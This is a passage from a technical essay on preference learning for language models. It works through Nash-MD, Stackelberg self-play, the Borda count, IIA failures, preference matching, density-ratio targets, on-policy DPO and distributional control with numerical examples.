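Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, avoids this. At each step it mixes the current policy with the reference model by taking a weighted average of their log-probabilities. It then multiplies the mixture's probability of each response by exp(η × win rate), where η is the step size and the win rate is measured against the mixture. After T steps, the forward KL from the equilibrium to the latest policy is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). This bound guarantees a divergence below 0.01 after about 800 steps at β = 1 and 80,000 at β = 0.1. The proof assumes exact win rates and a separate adjustable probability for every response,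 so it doesn't apply to neural networks.

For a summarisation task, Munos and colleagues trained networks with an approximate version of the method, in which one setting controls how much of the reference model goes into the opponent. PaLM 2 Large judged the results. With that setting at 0.125, the trained model beat an RLHF model in 60% of comparisons. The model trained by pure self-play won 49%, and the one trained against the fixed starting model won 15%. Munos and colleagues warn that the comparison isn't fair, because the methods relied on different learned models and had little tuning.

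The model trained specifically to beat the starting model did so 94% of the time, less often than the RLHF model, which did so 99% of the time. This suggests that optimisation, or a mismatch between the preference model and the judge, mattered more than the choice of target.

Ye and colleagues study how many comparisons are needed when the preference probabilities are unknown. With a fixed dataset, their bound on the distance from equilibrium is proportional to √(C/n), where n is the number of comparisons and C measures how poorly the data cover the equilibrium policy paired with every possible opponent. They expect C to be enormous for language models. For example, they measured a KL divergence of 456 between two Gemma models, where a developer might use one to collect data and train the other on it.

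They therefore propose collecting new comparisons during training. One policy approximates the equilibrium under the current preference model, while a second is used to find responses that model is uncertain about. The number of comparisons needed to reach an error of ε then grows roughly as 1/ε², provided the class of preference models contains the true one. In practice, they apply the IPO loss to pairs sampled from the current policy, so IPO's opponent changes during training instead of staying fixed. For the second policy, they pick the best of four samples.

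Three rounds of this raised a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 4.6% to 17.7%. DPO and IPO on a fixed dataset reached 9.3% and 9.4%. The results don't include DPO with fresh data, so the gain could come largely from the new comparisons rather than from dropping the Bradley–Terry assumption. Ye and colleagues also found that IPO usually failed to converge unless they divided each response's log-probability by its length, so they weren't training towards exactly the target above.

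### A leader and a follower

The players in Nash learning move simultaneously. Pásztor and colleagues let them move in turn, in what economists call a Stackelberg game. A leader writes a response, and a follower reads it and tries to write one that people will prefer. The leader anticipates this and looks for responses that are hard to improve on.

The problem is easier to solve when the players move in turn. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) gives formulas for both players' policies, for any payoff that depends on the two responses. The follower's policy is a tilted distribution whose reward is the probability of beating the leader's response. If both players have the same β, the leader's probability of giving a response is proportional to the reference probability of that response divided by the follower's Z for it.

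At β = 0.1, with the usual reference for both players, the leader's policy in the cycle gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.46, 0.41 and 0.13. The leader rarely chooses C because A beats it and the follower can easily produce A. The follower answers A with B 81% of the time, B with C 80% of the time, and C with A 94% of the time.

Feeding the follower its own answers therefore takes it around the cycle. Pásztor and colleagues see this as an advantage when a user's taste differs from the average annotator's. Without a penalty, the first response and two revisions would cover all three options, whereas independent draws from the Nash equilibrium would take 5.5 draws on average. However, revision never settles on an answer, which is a drawback.

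In experiments with models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, they report that the follower consistently beat the RLHF and Nash baselines and also improved the responses of models it hadn't trained with. The leader alone did about as well as the Nash policy. The follower's answer builds on a first attempt, so some of its advantage may come from the extra computation.

Formenti and colleagues prove that their algorithm's latest policies approach the equilibrium exponentially fast. The proof again covers policies with a separate probability for every response. But they use the game to choose which pairs of responses people will label, by having the players search for pairs on which several preference models disagree.

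### Hidden context and the Borda count

Preference datasets usually don't record who made each choice or what that person cared about. Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023) call this missing information hidden context. They link Bradley–Terry models fitted on pooled choices to the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate they rank below it.

Fitting the reward function matches each response's predicted wins to its actual wins. If all pairs are equally common, a response with a higher average win rate must therefore get a higher reward, which gives the same ranking as Borda points.

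A fitted reward function can contradict the majority. Suppose 60% of people rank the responses C, B, A, and the other 40% rank them B, A, C. C beats each of the others with 60% of the vote, so the Nash equilibrium without a penalty always gives C. But B has a higher average win rate than C, 70% against 60%, because everyone prefers B to A. The fitted rewards are 0 for A, 1.55 for B and 1.24 for C, so the model predicts that 58% of people would choose B over C, when in fact 60% prefer C.

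Neither answer is obviously wrong. If C contains a joke that the majority finds slightly amusing and the minority finds offensive, B may well be better for the population as a whole. But the Borda count uses only the rankings, not how strongly anyone feels. It would treat the minority's last-place ranking of C the same way if they merely disliked an awkward sentence.

The result also depends on which other options are in the data. Without A, the fit would favour C. IPO has the same property because its win rate is a Borda count that weights each competing option by how often the comparison model generates it.

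### When similar responses count as separate options

Some projects show annotators more than two responses and ask for the best. The usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model makes each response's chance of being chosen proportional to exp(reward). This implies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means the ratio of two responses' chances doesn't depend on which other responses are shown.

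*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong et al., 2024) illustrates the problem with guesses at a person's favourite pet. If half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, they will choose "dog" and "cat" equally often. Adding "feline" should split the cat lovers' choices and leave "dog" at one-half. A model that assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) instead predicts one-third for each.

A reward model fitted to such choices can give the less popular answer a higher reward. Suppose 60% of people prefer one kind of response and 40% prefer another, and annotators choose among two equivalent responses of the popular kind and one of the other. The two popular responses are each chosen 30% of the time and the unpopular one 40%, so the model gives the unpopular response a reward log(4/3) ≈ 0.29 higher than either of the others. If annotators instead compared one response of each kind, the unpopular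 response would correctly get a reward about 0.41 lower.

A starting model that already tends to write the popular kind of response makes this worse. Xu and colleagues prove that, with two kinds of response and a reward model that distinguishes only between the kinds, the reversal happens when the popular kind's popularity is below a threshold. I calculate from their formula that this threshold is 66% if the starting model writes the popular kind 80% of the time and annotators see four responses at once.

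The trained policy then stops producing the popular kind altogether, although the outcome is this extreme because the KL penalty in their objective loses relative weight as the dataset grows.

The effect also appeared in a reward model built on a small PaLM 2 model. The data were answers to one question about Robert Oppenheimer, and GPT-4 simulated the annotators, choosing GPT-4's answers over GPT-3.5's about 70% of the time. Trained on pairs, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. Trained on sets of one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, it did worse than chance. In those sets, each GPT-4 answer won about 23% of the time and the GPT-3.5 answer about 30%, so a model that satisfies IIA had to score the GPT-3.5 answer higher. One question and simulated annotators aren't enough to show how large the effect is in practice, but the same arithmetic applies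 to any dataset with near-duplicates.

Xu and colleagues say the flaw is "not pronounced" in the usual pipeline, which fits a reward model to pairwise comparisons. Methods designed to match the share of people who hold each view can fail even with pairwise comparisons, because a view that can be phrased in more ways gets more total probability.

### Is Bradley–Terry good enough in practice?

Even if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong in principle, using it may reduce accuracy only slightly. The most direct evidence comes from Ye and colleagues, who trained a reward model and a preference model from the same starting model on the same comparisons. The table gives both models' accuracy on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known.

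| Category | Gemma 2B, reward model | Gemma 2B, preference model | Llama 3 8B, reward model | Llama 3 8B, preference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.0% | 96.0% | 99.4% | 98.9% |
| Difficult chat | 40.8% | 40.5% | 65.0% | 65.2% |
| Safety | 81.2% | 82.8% | 87.7% | 89.5% |
| Reasoning | 74.2% | 80.7% | 87.8% | 94.8% |

The preference model is clearly better only at reasoning, which here means mathematics and code. Preference cycles are least plausible there, since an answer is either correct or not. The gain more likely comes from comparing two solutions side by side, which makes errors easier to find.

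Ye and colleagues also note that reward models predict human choices only about 70% of the time, and suggest that the Bradley–Terry model is too simple. But annotators in early RLHF projects agreed with one another about as often, and noisy choices would limit accuracy even if the Bradley–Terry model were exactly true.

Azar and colleagues add that standard RLHF handles unanimous labels better than DPO does, because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite.

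This evidence supports using Bradley–Terry rewards when most people would agree on the better answer. It is less informative about divisive prompts, because a benchmark that marks one response in each pair as better can't detect cyclic preferences or cases where the reward model's ranking contradicts the majority preference.

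## Rewards that encode the log-probabilities of a target model

If 60% of people prefer one of two responses, a developer might want a model that gives that response 60% of the time. The targets described so far generally don't do this. KL-penalised RLHF with a small β and the Nash equilibrium both give the more popular response almost always. Getting 60% requires assuming that people's choices reveal the probabilities of an ideal model.

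Write t(y) for the probability that this target model gives response y. The assumption is that

odds of choosing y₁ over y₂ = (t(y₁)/t(y₂))^γ,

where γ is a positive number. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log of these odds is the difference in reward, so the reward is γ log t(y) plus a constant. Solving for t gives

t(y) = exp(r(y)/γ) / Σ exp(r(y′)/γ).

In the running example with γ = 1, the exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, so t is (0.09, 0.24, 0.67). The reference model doesn't appear in the formula, so it doesn't affect t. At γ = 0.5, C's probability rises to 0.87, and at γ = 2 it falls to 0.51. People choose C over B 73% of the time in all three cases, so comparisons alone can't determine γ.

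### Reward fitting as density estimation

Density estimation means inferring a probability distribution from data. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) shows that reward modelling is a form of density estimation if annotators choose according to the rule above with γ = 1. With unlimited comparisons covering every pair, the fitted reward is log t(y) plus a constant.

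In a simulation to check this, a synthetic annotator with a two-peaked distribution over the numbers from −10 to 10 chose one number from each of 32,768 random pairs. A small network was fitted to these choices, and exponentiating and rescaling its output recovered both peaks. A separate reward model isn't necessary, because if log π(y) replaces the reward in the Bradley–Terry loss, the loss is lowest when the policy is t itself.

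DPO has a different target because its loss also contains the reference model's probabilities. At β = 1, its target in the example is (0.18, 0.29, 0.53). Whether this is the annotators' own distribution depends on how they choose, and the same comparisons can arise in two ways. If their choices depend on how much more likely each response is under t than under the reference model, DPO's target is their distribution. If their choices depend on t alone, their distribution is (0.09, 0.24, 0.67), and DPO distorts it by multiplying it by the reference model's probabilities.

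### When the model of the annotator is wrong

In another simulation by Dumoulin and colleagues, one annotator likes iced coffee and the other likes hot coffee. A randomly chosen annotator makes each comparison, and the dataset doesn't record which one. A model fitted as if there were a single annotator learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither likes.

A version with three options shows why. Suppose the first annotator's probabilities for iced, lukewarm and hot coffee are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the second's are the reverse. The first chooses iced over lukewarm 91% of the time and the second 10%, for an average of about 50%. The other two pairs also average about 50%, so the three fitted rewards are nearly equal. The fitted distribution therefore gives lukewarm coffee a probability of 33%, whereas averaging the two annotators' distributions would give it 9%. Dumoulin and colleagues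 separated the two annotators in the toy setting by fitting a mixture of two models, but the same approach failed on language.

Their language experiment used two models as synthetic annotators, one trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and the other on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens. The annotator built from the long-sentence model chose short sentences over long ones 97% of the time, because any particular long sentence is less likely than a short one. If each token has a probability of 0.1, a 10-token sentence has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ and a 40-token sentence 10⁻⁴⁰. A model can write almost only long sentences and still give each one a tiny probability, because there are so many of them.

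Dumoulin and colleagues corrected for this by raising each probability to the power of 1/length, which cut the 97% to 5%. They then drew half the comparisons from each annotator, and the trained model wrote many medium-length sentences, which neither annotator preferred. When a single annotator liked both short and long sentences, the model learned to write both.

A small γ also reduces the length bias but doesn't remove it. At γ = 0.01, the odds in favour of the 10-token sentence fall from 10³⁰ to 2.

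### Preference matching

Suppose 60% of people prefer one of two answers and the reference model gives each a probability of one-half. The odds in favour of the popular answer are 1.5, so the reward gap is log 1.5 ≈ 0.41. KL-penalised RLHF at β = 0.1 multiplies this gap by 10, which raises the odds to 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 and gives the popular answer a probability of 98%.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, propose replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. The objective becomes

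E_π[r(y)] − Σ π(y) log π(y),

where the second part, the entropy, is larger when the policy spreads its probability more evenly. The maximum is exp(r(y)), rescaled to sum to one, which is t at γ = 1. The popular answer now gets 60%. They call this property preference matching.

They also prove that entropy is essentially the only bonus that works. Suppose the bonus for a response is some function R of its own probability. At the optimum, r(y) plus the derivative of πR(π) must be the same for every response. Preference matching requires r(y) to equal log π(y) plus a constant, so the derivative of πR(π) must be −log π plus a constant. Integrating gives

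R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

Both constants add the same amount to every policy's total, so only −log π affects the result, and its average is the entropy.

Standard RLHF can miss the 60% because of β, the reference model, or both. When β = 1, the target gives the popular answer exactly 60% if the reference model gives both answers equal probability. If the reference model gives the popular answer 90%, the target gives it 93%, and if the reference model gives it 10%, the target gives it only 14%. Xiao and colleagues use "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the trained model virtually ignores a minority's preference. They show that replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence doesn't remove the reference model's influence.

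Preference matching is KL-penalised RLHF with β = 1 and a reference model that makes every response equally likely. Its entropy bonus acts as the KL penalty because, with k possible responses, the entropy is log k minus the KL divergence from a uniform distribution. Setting β = 1 is as important as the uniform reference, because an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.1 would again give the popular answer a probability of 98%.

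Preference matching guarantees that the policy matches the reward model, but the reward model may not match people's preferences. In the previous section's Borda count example, the fitted rewards were 0 for A, 1.55 for B and 1.24 for C, so preference matching gives A 11%, B 51% and C 38%. Yet 60% of people ranked C first, and nobody ranked A first.

Xiao and colleagues want a model to match annotators' preferences only on prompts without a single correct answer. This restriction is necessary because if 10% of annotators choose a wrong proof over a correct one, a preference-matching model will give the wrong proof 10% of the time.

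### Adapting the entropy bonus to language

Applying the entropy bonus directly severely damaged one language model. Xiao and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the inverse of the typical probability per token, so lower values mean more predictable text. OPT-1.3B had a perplexity of about 7 after standard RLHF and 2,344 after training with the entropy bonus. Llama-2-7B's perplexity rose much less, from 5.5 to 7.2.

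The uniform reference is the likely cause. OPT has 50,272 possible tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish. Suppose 10²⁰ of them make sense. At γ = 1, those would need a reward about 62 higher than the rest to get half of the total probability. Annotators rarely see gibberish, so a reward model learns little about how low to score it.

Xiao and colleagues therefore use the entropy bonus only for responses whose reference probability is at least α, and keep the KL penalty for the others. The target is then proportional to exp(r(y)) above the threshold and to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)) below it. With α = 0.25 in the running example, C is below the threshold and the target is (0.19, 0.52, 0.28). A and B are in the ratio that people's choices imply, but C is now less likely than B, although 73% of people prefer C to B.

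In the experiments, α was between 0.1 and 0.5. No long response has a probability that high, so the implementation presumably applies the threshold to individual tokens. A response's weight in the target would then be exp(r(y)) times the product of the reference probabilities of its rare tokens. Two responses would have the right ratio only if that product were the same for both, so the theorem about whole responses wouldn't cover the experiments.

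Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses to each prompt and calculated the first one's share of their combined probability under the trained model. They used KL divergence to compare this share with the reward model's predicted chance that people would choose the first response. For OPT-1.3B, the new method reduced the average divergence from 1.16 to 0.68. The table gives the Llama-2-7B results at the α with the lowest divergence. Both methods use the same rewards, divided by β.

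| β | Divergence, standard RLHF | Divergence, new method | Length in tokens, standard RLHF | Length in tokens, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.33 | 131 | 256 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.46 | 115 | 253 |
| 1 | 2.23 | 1.57 | 108 | 254 |

Even the lowest of these divergences is large. A model would have a divergence of about 1.3 if it always gave a response that, according to the reward model, only 26% of people would choose.

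Length may account for part of the improvement. Xiao and colleagues suggest that differences in length make the probability ratio between two responses so extreme. With the new method, responses averaged about 255 tokens, which looks like a length limit, so most pairs must have been similar in length. Differences in length also weaken their evidence for preference collapse, which is that one response's share of the reference model's probability for the pair was usually close to 0 or 1. The model had just generated both responses, so both were evidently plausible outputs.

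### Learning a distribution from comparisons

Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF*, allow any γ and make recovering the target model the whole purpose of training. They argue that as comparisons accumulate, standard RLHF must either hold β fixed, in which case the reference model keeps its influence however much data there is, or shrink β towards zero, in which case the policy collapses onto the response with the highest reward.

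This is a dilemma only if the KL penalty is a temporary aid for when data are scarce. On the Bayesian reading in the first section, the reference model is part of the target, and RLHF with a fixed β gets closer to that target as data accumulate. Yun and colleagues' alternative also has a fixed parameter, γ, and would collapse in the same way if γ shrank to zero.

They derive three training objectives from the assumption. Preference maximum likelihood fits the policy directly to people's choices, with the loss

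−log σ(γ log(π(y_w)/π(y_l))),

which is the DPO loss without the reference model.

Preference distillation first fits a reward model, then trains the policy to match the reward model's choice probabilities. If the reward model predicts that 73% of people would choose C over B, the loss for that pair is lowest when the policy makes C exp(1/γ) times as likely as B. The ratio is finite even if every annotator chose C, as long as the reward model's scores are finite. The closest existing method is REBEL, which uses a squared loss instead.

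The third objective, reverse KL, is the average reward plus γ times the entropy. Maximising it minimises KL(π, t), just as maximising J minimises the reverse KL to the tilted distribution. It requires reinforcement learning, as RLHF does.

In practice, Yun and colleagues add a KL penalty with weight β to each of the three. With reverse KL, the target is then proportional to

π_ref(y)^(β/(β+γ)) × t(y)^(γ/(β+γ)),

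a compromise between the reference model and the target model. With β = γ = 1, this gives (0.25, 0.32, 0.43) in the running example.

### Error bounds and their conditions

The bounds limit KL(t, π), the forward KL from the target model to the trained policy. Let n be the number of comparisons, N_P the number of candidate policies and N_R the number of candidate reward functions. C_P, for the policies, and C_R, for the reward functions, measure how poorly the comparison data cover the target. The bounds below omit constants and the allowed probability of failure.

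| Objective | Closest existing method | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Preference maximum likelihood | DPO | C_P log N_P / (γ²n) |
| Preference distillation | REBEL | C_P log N_P / (γ²n) |
| Reverse KL | RLHF | log N_P / n + C_R log N_R / (γ²n) |

For example, suppose log N_P is 1,000, log N_R is 100, both coverage numbers are 10 and γ is 1. The bound is then 2,000/n for reverse KL and 10,000/n for the other two. Reverse KL has the smaller bound because it needs the responses in the dataset only for the simpler task of fitting a reward. Distillation can have a smaller bound than the table gives if its second stage uses responses from a strong reference model.

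Yun and colleagues describe this as the first theoretical confirmation that RLHF outperforms DPO. That seems too strong, because the results are upper bounds on the error, and a method with a higher bound can still have the smaller error. The result also concerns an objective with an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty that RLHF uses.

The proofs assume that choices follow the rule exactly, that the target model is among a finite set of candidate policies, and that training finds the best candidate. For the second and third objectives, the candidates must also include every distribution that the reward functions can produce. The proofs also set β to zero, although the practical versions usually don't.

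The hidden constants grow exponentially with the spread of log-probabilities. In the running example at γ = 1, the constant for preference maximum likelihood is about 12 million. If two responses have log-probabilities that differ by 47, the standard deviation that Yang and colleagues found for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the constant would exceed 10⁸⁰. The theorems therefore show how the error shrinks with more data, but they don't guarantee that it will be small for a real language model.

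Yun and colleagues also ran a simulation with ten prompts, ten responses and choices that followed the rule at γ = 0.5. As data accumulated, the error of reverse KL kept falling, while the error of RLHF levelled off above zero even with the best β for each sample size. The target and reference models were both nearly uniform, so RLHF's remaining error can only have been about 0.005.

### Do good scores support the assumption?

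Yun and colleagues compared each objective with its closest existing method. For summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against human-written ones. For chat, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and evaluated it on standard benchmarks. All figures are win rates in per cent.

| Test | DPO | Preference maximum likelihood | REBEL | Preference distillation | RLHF | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
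| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3 | 49.1 | 71.0 | 73.8 | 72.0 | 73.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 55.6 | 59.0 | 82.5 | 83.9 | 82.0 | 84.0 |
| Chat, AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | 44.7 | 53.2 | 52.0 | 54.5 | – | – |
| Chat, Arena-Hard | 45.1 | 46.5 | 39.8 | 41.9 | – | – |

The new objective scores higher in every comparison, but most of the gaps are small. With about 600 test posts, each summarisation win rate has a sampling error of 1.5 to 2 percentage points, though using the same posts for every method makes the comparisons somewhat more precise. The one large gain is 8.5 points over DPO on AlpacaEval 2, but the gain on Arena-Hard is only 1.4 points. On a third chat benchmark, MT-Bench, the scores in each pair differ by at most 0.02 on a ten-point scale.

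Even large gains in win rate wouldn't confirm that people's choices encode a target model, because win rate doesn't measure whether a policy has the right distribution. If the response with the higher reward always wins, the policy (0.09, 0.24, 0.67) wins 78% of comparisons against the reference model in the running example, while a policy that always answers C wins 90%. A method that recovered the target model perfectly would therefore score lower than one that collapsed onto a single response.

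The settings also kept the models away from their supposed targets. For the summaries, reverse KL used a weight of 0.05 on the KL penalty and 0.01 on the entropy, so the target distribution gives the reference model an exponent of 5/6 and the target model only 1/6. With the same five-to-one ratio and γ = 1, the running example's target distribution is (0.41, 0.32, 0.27), which is much closer to the reference model than to t.

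Yun and colleagues then generated the summaries at a temperature of 0.1 for DPO and preference maximum likelihood, and 0.7 for the other methods. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely. At 0.1, a 60–40 split between two tokens becomes 98–2, so the judge evaluated summaries from a sharper distribution than the one the model had learned.

The values of γ are also hard to reconcile with the assumption. On the same summarisation data, γ was 0.01 for preference maximum likelihood and 0.1 for preference distillation. If 60% of people prefer one summary to another, the target model makes it 58 times as likely at γ = 0.1 and about 4 × 10¹⁷ times as likely at γ = 0.01. If γ described how annotators choose, it wouldn't change with the training method. It seems to be a setting that developers adjust to get good scores.

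### Should better answers be more frequent?

People can prefer one answer without thinking that a model should give it more often. Suppose a user asks for the roll of a die, and 60% of annotators choose a 4 over a 6 because 4 looks more random. The fitted target model then gives 4 more often than 6, although a fair die gives both equally often. A direct test of the assumption would ask people how often a model should give each answer and compare their replies with their choices between answers. Dumoulin and colleagues used only synthetic annotators, and the experiments by Yun and colleagues didn't include such a test.

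A second problem is that the assumption applies to exact wordings, while people mostly care about what an answer means. Suppose 60% of people prefer one answer to another, and the first has two equally good wordings while the second has only one. People prefer each wording of the first answer to the second answer at odds of 1.5 to 1. At γ = 1, the target probabilities are in the ratio 1.5 to 1.5 to 1, which gives the first answer 75% in total. With ten wordings, it would get 94%.

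### Comparing density ratios

Both the wording problem and the length bias become much less serious if people's choices depend on t(y)/π_ref(y), the density ratio between the target and the reference model. The assumption is then

odds of choosing y₁ over y₂ = ([t(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)] / [t(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)])^γ,

and the target model is the tilted distribution with β = γ. This is the rule under which DPO recovers the annotators' distribution.

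Suppose the reference model gives each of the two answers a probability of one-half, and splits the first answer's half evenly between its two wordings. At γ = 1, each of these wordings gets a weight of 0.25 × 1.5, and the second answer gets 0.5 × 1. The first answer then gets 60% of the total weight, as intended, because splitting an answer between wordings divides its reference probability as well as its target probability. An extra token also lowers both probabilities in the ratio. Gibberish stays rare because the reference model rarely writes it.

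The two assumptions differ most clearly when half of people prefer each answer. The density-ratio rule then implies that the reference model already had the right proportions, even if these were 90 to 10, while the original rule implies that the two answers should be equally common. The density-ratio rule seems more sensible when the answers are two wordings of the same opinion, and the original rule seems more sensible when they are different opinions, but a comparison dataset doesn't label which kind of pair it contains.

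### Learning density ratios from fresh comparisons

In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) adopt the goal of recovering a target model, but define that model by the density-ratio rule. At γ = 1, their target in the running example is (0.18, 0.29, 0.53). They study how many comparisons DPO needs when it keeps the original dataset and when it is on-policy, collecting a new batch from the latest policy in every round.

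Each improvement in the policy makes the next batch more informative, because the batch covers the possible responses better. Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, while the target is close to uniform. Two random responses from the reference model differ only 4% of the time, and one pair in 5,000 compares B with C. Once training has made the policy nearly uniform, two responses differ 67% of the time, and 22% of pairs compare B with C.

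Kim and colleagues prove that with large enough batches, the error of on-policy DPO shrinks by at least a constant factor per round. Reaching an error of ε therefore takes on the order of C log(1/ε) total comparisons. Here C measures how poorly a policy may cover the target when it is as far from the target as the reference model may be. In the worst case, any method that only has comparisons of the reference model's responses needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons. For ε = 0.01, that is about 2,000 times as many, ignoring constants.

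The proof assumes exact Bradley–Terry choices and a policy whose log density ratios are linear in a fixed set of features, up to a constant for each prompt. It also assumes that the policy can represent the target. Shi and colleagues found that online DPO can remain worse than RLHF when the policy can't represent the target, so the two results are compatible.

On-policy DPO still needs a first batch of about C comparisons, which may be enormous if the reference model is far from the target. Kim and colleagues therefore also propose choosing some of the pairs in advance so that they cover the features well, which removes the dependence on C and guarantees convergence in two rounds. When a reward model is available, they develop on-policy methods that learn from differences in reward instead of individual choices. This avoids the randomness of those choices and gives faster rates when the rewards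 are exact. They report that on-policy training also beat training on a fixed dataset in language model experiments, and that their methods improved steadily from round to round while some existing ones got worse.

A target model without the reference model's probabilities would be harder to learn in this way. It can give substantial probability to text that the reference model almost never generates, so C would probably be much larger and the first batch would contain few useful comparisons.

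## Training towards a target distribution stated in advance

Some faults in a language model are hard to describe with a reward. Suppose a model writes biographies, and only 7% of them are about women. No single biography is wrong, so a verifier has nothing to reject, and annotators who compare two biographies have no reason to prefer either. The fault is in the proportion across all the model's responses. A developer can state the desired proportion and train the model towards a distribution that has it.

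*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) presents a version of this approach called generation with distributional control (GDC). The developer chooses features of a response, such as whether it is about a woman, and sets a target average for each. Many distributions usually meet these constraints. The target p is the one with the smallest KL(p, π_ref), so the model changes no more than the constraints require.

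### Constraints on every response and on averages

If the required average of a yes/no feature is 1, every response must have the feature. In the running example, requiring every answer to be B or C gives the target (0, 0.6, 0.4), which is the same distribution as the filtered model.

Requiring an average between 0 and 1 restricts the responses only as a group. Suppose C should make up half of all answers. The target is then (0.31, 0.19, 0.50), which keeps A and B in a ratio of 5 to 3 and has a KL divergence of 0.22 from the reference. The distribution (0.5, 0, 0.5) also gives C half the time, but its divergence is 0.46. Combining both constraints gives (0, 0.5, 0.5).

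For constraints on averages, the target has the form

p(y) = π_ref(y) exp(λφ(y)) / Z,

where φ(y) is the value of the feature and λ is a number that makes the average come out right. With several features, each has its own λ, and the exponents add up. In the example, the odds of C must rise from 0.25 to 1, so exp(λ) = 4. A constraint on every response corresponds to an infinite λ.

This is the tilted distribution with λφ in place of reward/β. If the feature is the reward itself, the target is that of KL-penalised RLHF. For instance, the β = 1 target of (0.18, 0.29, 0.53) is the distribution closest to the reference among those with an average reward of 1.35. Choosing β is therefore equivalent to choosing the target's average reward.

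A developer could also reach the half-C target by giving C a reward of log 4 ≈ 1.39 and the other answers 0, with β = 1. That reward doesn't measure how good C is, because it depends on how often the reference model already gives C. If the reference model gave C 40% of the time, the reward needed would be 0.41.

To find λ, Khalifa and colleagues draw a batch of responses from the reference model, weight each one by exp(λφ), and adjust λ until the weighted average of φ reaches its target. In a batch of 1,000 responses with 200 Cs, giving each C a weight of 4 makes the Cs count as much as the other 800 responses.

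### The distributional policy gradient

The formula for p gives the relative probability of two finished responses, but a language model has to choose one token at a time. Khalifa and colleagues therefore train a network π to approximate p by minimising the forward KL, KL(p, π). The distributional policy gradient (DPG), a 2019 algorithm, minimises this divergence using samples from another model q instead of from p.

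It starts from P(y), the target without its normalising constant. If every answer must be B or C, P is zero for A and equal to the reference probability for B and C, which gives (0, 0.3, 0.2).

Next, it estimates the constant Z, the sum of P over all responses, by averaging P(y)/q(y) over samples from q. If q is (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), the ratios are 0, 1.5 and 0.33, and their average under q is 0.5.

Each sample then gets an importance weight, p(y)/q(y), which corrects for the difference between the target p and the model q that generated the sample. The weights here are 0 for A, 3 for B and 0.67 for C. The update raises the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to its weight.

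If q is the current policy, the weights average 1, and subtracting 1 from each reduces noise without changing the average update. This leaves −1 for A, 2 for B and −0.33 for C. Training makes C less likely even though C is allowed, because the policy produces it 60% of the time and the target only 40%. Reinforcement learning with a 0/1 reward would make both B and C more likely. When the policy matches the target, every response it produces has a weight of 1, and the updates stop.

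P is a good target but a bad reward, because a policy that always answers B gets the highest average reward. When Khalifa and colleagues used a target distribution as the reward for GPT-2, with a constraint that text should be very positive, all 10,000 samples were the same sentence thanking readers for supporting journalism. With PPO and a KL penalty, two sentences made up about 8,000 of the 10,000 samples. Each of the GDC samples they print occurred only once.

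In their version of DPG, q starts as the reference model. They replace it with the current policy whenever the policy is closer to the target than q is, by an estimate of the forward KL. Across 17 constraints on single responses, such as containing the word "Paris", GDC came closer to the target than the reinforcement-learning methods did. After 30,000 steps, the share of responses that met the constraint was below 100% but still rising.

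The table gives results for a GPT-2 model trained on Wikipedia biographies. The four professions in the middle rows were part of one run.

| Constraint | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 50% women | 7.4% | About 36% |
| 40% science | 1.5% | 20% |
| 40% art | 10% | 32% |
| 10% business | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| 10% sports | 19.5% | 11.9% |
| All scientists, 50% women | 1.2% and 7.4% | 74.7% and 28.8% |

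Every proportion moved in the right direction, but the ones that had to rise a lot fell well short. Some of the shortfall for women may come from λ. Khalifa and colleagues stop adjusting it once the squared distance from the desired averages is below 0.01, so with a single constraint, a λ that yields just over 40% women would pass. For science, the squared distance is 0.04 on its own, so this tolerance can't explain the result, and the network must have missed its target.

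### Changing the divergence

Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, generalise DPG to any f-divergence and any target whose probabilities they can calculate. Each f-divergence has its own convex function f, and the gradient of the divergence between policy and target is the average, over the policy's own responses, of

f′(π(y)/p(y)) ∇ log π(y).

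This has the form of a policy gradient with −f′(π(y)/p(y)) as the reward. Unlike an ordinary reward, it changes with the policy. The table shows its value for a response whose target probability is 0, or is half, twice or 1,000 times its probability under the policy. A constant added to each row makes the value zero when the two probabilities are equal.

| Divergence | 0 | ½ | 2 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
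| Forward KL | −1 | −0.5 | 1 | 999 |
| Reverse KL | −∞ | −0.69 | 0.69 | 6.9 |
| Jensen–Shannon | −0.69 | −0.29 | 0.41 | 6.2 |
| Total variation | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

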